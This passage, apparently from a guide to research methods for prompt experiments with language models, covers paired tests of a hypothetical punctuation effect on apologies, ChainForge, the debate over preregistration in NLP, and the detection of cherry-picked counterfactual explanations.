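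Suppose the model apologises in 41 of the 200 answers without the full stop and in 23 of the 200 with it. Ten requests got an apology both ways, 31 only without the full stop, and 13 only with it. The test uses only the 44 requests in the last two groups. If the full stop made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 31 to 13 would occur about one time in 100. The estimated increase in apologies without the full stop is 9 percentage points, plus or minus about 6. This would be good evidence for the hunch, unless the requests that started with a small letter also got about 40 apologies.

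As with Lynch's December test, sending 20 requests ten times each is no substitute for sending 200 different requests. In the extreme case, the temperature is zero and every repetition gives the same answer. Suppose the model then apologises for four of the 20 requests without the full stop and two with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Counting every repetition as a separate answer turns this into 40 out of 200 against 20 out of 200, and an ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.005. A researcher who repeats requests at a higher temperature should first calculate the difference in apology rates for each request, then analyse those 20 differences.

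If the effect holds up, the researcher can run the same test on another version of the model. An effect that appears in only one version may still be real there, but it does not support a claim about language models in general. The write-up should state how many ideas the researcher tried in the sandbox and how many of them were then tested on new requests. The second number matters more to a reader, because ten such tests of false ideas have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one positive result.

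### Running the test in ChainForge

ChainForge, the tool that Arawjo used to retest the December claim, can handle most of the repetitive work. It is free and open-source, and users set up a test by connecting boxes on a screen, with little or no programming. One box holds the prompts, another sends them to the chosen models, a third scores the answers and a fourth plots the scores. Arawjo and colleagues give the number of answers, for prompts without an earlier conversation, as

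prompts × models × responses per prompt.

For the full-stop test, the researcher could import a table of 600 prompts, three for each request, with a column that labels the prompt version. Sending each prompt once to two versions of the model would produce 1,200 answers. The labels stay attached to the answers, so ChainForge can plot the scores by prompt version. The scoring box can run a short program that searches for words such as "sorry", or use another language model to apply the written definition. The researcher can export everything to a spreadsheet for the paired analysis and share the whole set-up as a file.

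ChainForge saves money by storing the answers it has collected and sending only new queries, so rerunning an unchanged test returns the stored answers and is not a replication. Its designers also wanted users to be able to change prompts, models and scoring at any time. This helps during a search, but in a confirmatory test it allows the adjustments that a written plan should prevent. They describe their main goal as supporting "on-demand" evaluations, as opposed to "paper-quality" ones.

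The user study also suggests that software alone doesn't get people to test their hunches. About half of the participants only tried a few prompts and revised them. One participant, who rated themselves an expert programmer and had done research on image models, built a complete chain for scoring and plotting answers and then sent a single prompt through it. The sessions lasted only 75 minutes, so some participants might have gone further in longer ones.

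### The dispute over preregistration

The main argument for preregistration in NLP is that it separates exploration from confirmation. Exploratory work needs no registration, and a registered plan shows readers which results came from a test and which from a search. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers that mentioned preregistration in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of NLP research. They also favour registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results. This would give negative results, such as a finding that a full stop makes no difference, the same chance of publication as positive ones.

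Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) replied in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, written largely as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny and Socart. Socart worries that if registered studies seem more trustworthy, supervisors will steer their students towards questions with predictable answers. His example is a 2019 study of multilingual BERT, which found that what the model learned in one language transferred to others, even those with a different script, and transferred best between languages with similar structures. Socart asks how the researchers could have known beforehand which of these patterns would matter. Zeny answers that such a study could count as exploratory and would not have to be registered.

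Zeny's answer works only if reviewers respect exploratory research. In *Position*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers in machine learning often don't, and that most experimental work in the field is exploration presented as confirmation. In a typical paper, researchers introduce a method and show that it beats older ones, but they understand their own method best and also choose the datasets and the measure of success. Herrmann and colleagues cite a comparison of survival-time prediction methods in which almost any one could achieve almost any rank, depending on choices like these. They want researchers to label exploration openly and journals to value it. They also want more replications, and more comparisons by people with no stake in the result.

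They also warn against routinely adding a significance test to a study. Such tests assume a random sample from a defined population, and the datasets in machine-learning papers are seldom such samples. The 200 requests are a random sample of the suitable messages in one public collection, so the test is valid for that set of messages. Whether the result extends to everything people type into chatbots is a matter of judgement.

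Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) surveyed a neighbouring field in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, examining 115 biostatistics articles that tested methods on real or simulated data. None described any of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated its hypotheses explicitly. Of the 115 articles, 106 tested at least one method that they also proposed. Many reported that results were "as expected" without having said what the researchers expected. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues call exploratory results that look like tests "pseudo-confirmatory findings". The survey shows that readers usually can't tell whether a result is exploratory or confirmatory, but it doesn't measure how many of the results are wrong. It also isn't independent support for *Position*, because three researchers, including Herrmann and Lange, worked on both.

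Preregistration would make the distinction visible, but researchers can game it. They can look at their data, find a pattern, and register it as a prediction about the same data. Søgaard and his co-authors imagine Hippocrates studying soldiers with head injuries, starting with two ideas, that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of reason. After a first look at the soldiers, he quietly drops the idea about the heart and registers the other. More subtly, researchers can get a result, search the literature for a paper that predicted it, and present that paper's hypothesis as their starting point. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept that nobody can stop a dishonest researcher from registering a finished study, or from registering several plans and mentioning only the one that worked, but they argue that greater openness makes fraud harder.

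Some of these objections are less serious for prompt experiments. Socart points out that most NLP papers reuse existing datasets, so requiring researchers to register before data collection would allow only one registered study per dataset. But the full-stop researcher can draw 200 new requests within minutes. A sceptic can do the same as long as the model remains available, and running that test is a better check than relying on a time stamp.

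Søgaard and colleagues argue that mistakes in NLP are usually quick and easy to correct, so researchers should only have to register confirmatory studies in areas where a false positive could do serious harm, such as medicine or law. This seems a sensible compromise for sandbox findings. A mistaken belief about full stops won't harm anyone, and a dated note with the claim, the rule for choosing requests and the planned analysis gives the researcher most of the benefit of registration. A claim that a medical chatbot gives worse advice to people who make spelling mistakes should have a public plan, because a false positive there could do harm.

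### What a reader cannot check afterwards

If a researcher publishes only the best examples, other people may have no way to find out. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, using models that make decisions from tables of personal data. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision, such as "with €10,000 more income, you would have got the loan". One decision usually has many valid explanations. A lender might say that it always gives the one with the fewest changes, but secretly avoid any that mention gender. Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the best one available under the provider's real ranking rule.

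In one simulation, a provider avoided explanations that involved sex, marital status or relationship, and an auditor could rerun the provider's stated procedure. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but eight of the first 100 exposed the cherry-picking. An auditor who checked a random ten of those 100 would have a 42 percent chance of missing all eight. When the provider instead claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's actual details, the auditor needed only ten cases to expose the deception, because that rule leaves far fewer ties.

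Average quality scores did not reliably reveal the cherry-picking either. The software that generates the explanations makes random choices, and its results varied a lot between runs. In 25 of 100 matched comparisons, the runs that avoided sensitive details needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted runs, so the cherry-picked explanations looked better by that measure.

Hinns and his co-authors did not test language models, so their detection rates don't apply to prompts, but one of their conclusions doesn't depend on the type of model. Reproducing a result shows that the stated procedure can produce it, not that the researcher reported everything else they tried. A reader who sends the full-stop researcher's favourite request and gets the same apology has confirmed that the example is real, but still can't tell whether it was the best of three requests or three hundred.

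Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting researchers' choices beforehand rather than trying to detect cherry-picking later. If a procedure involves chance, its random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices) should come from a list declared in advance. In the full-stop test, the seed determines which 200 requests the researcher draws from the collection. A researcher free to choose the seed could draw five sets, test them all and publish only the best result. Even if punctuation had no effect, at least one of the five would show a significant difference about 23 percent of the time.
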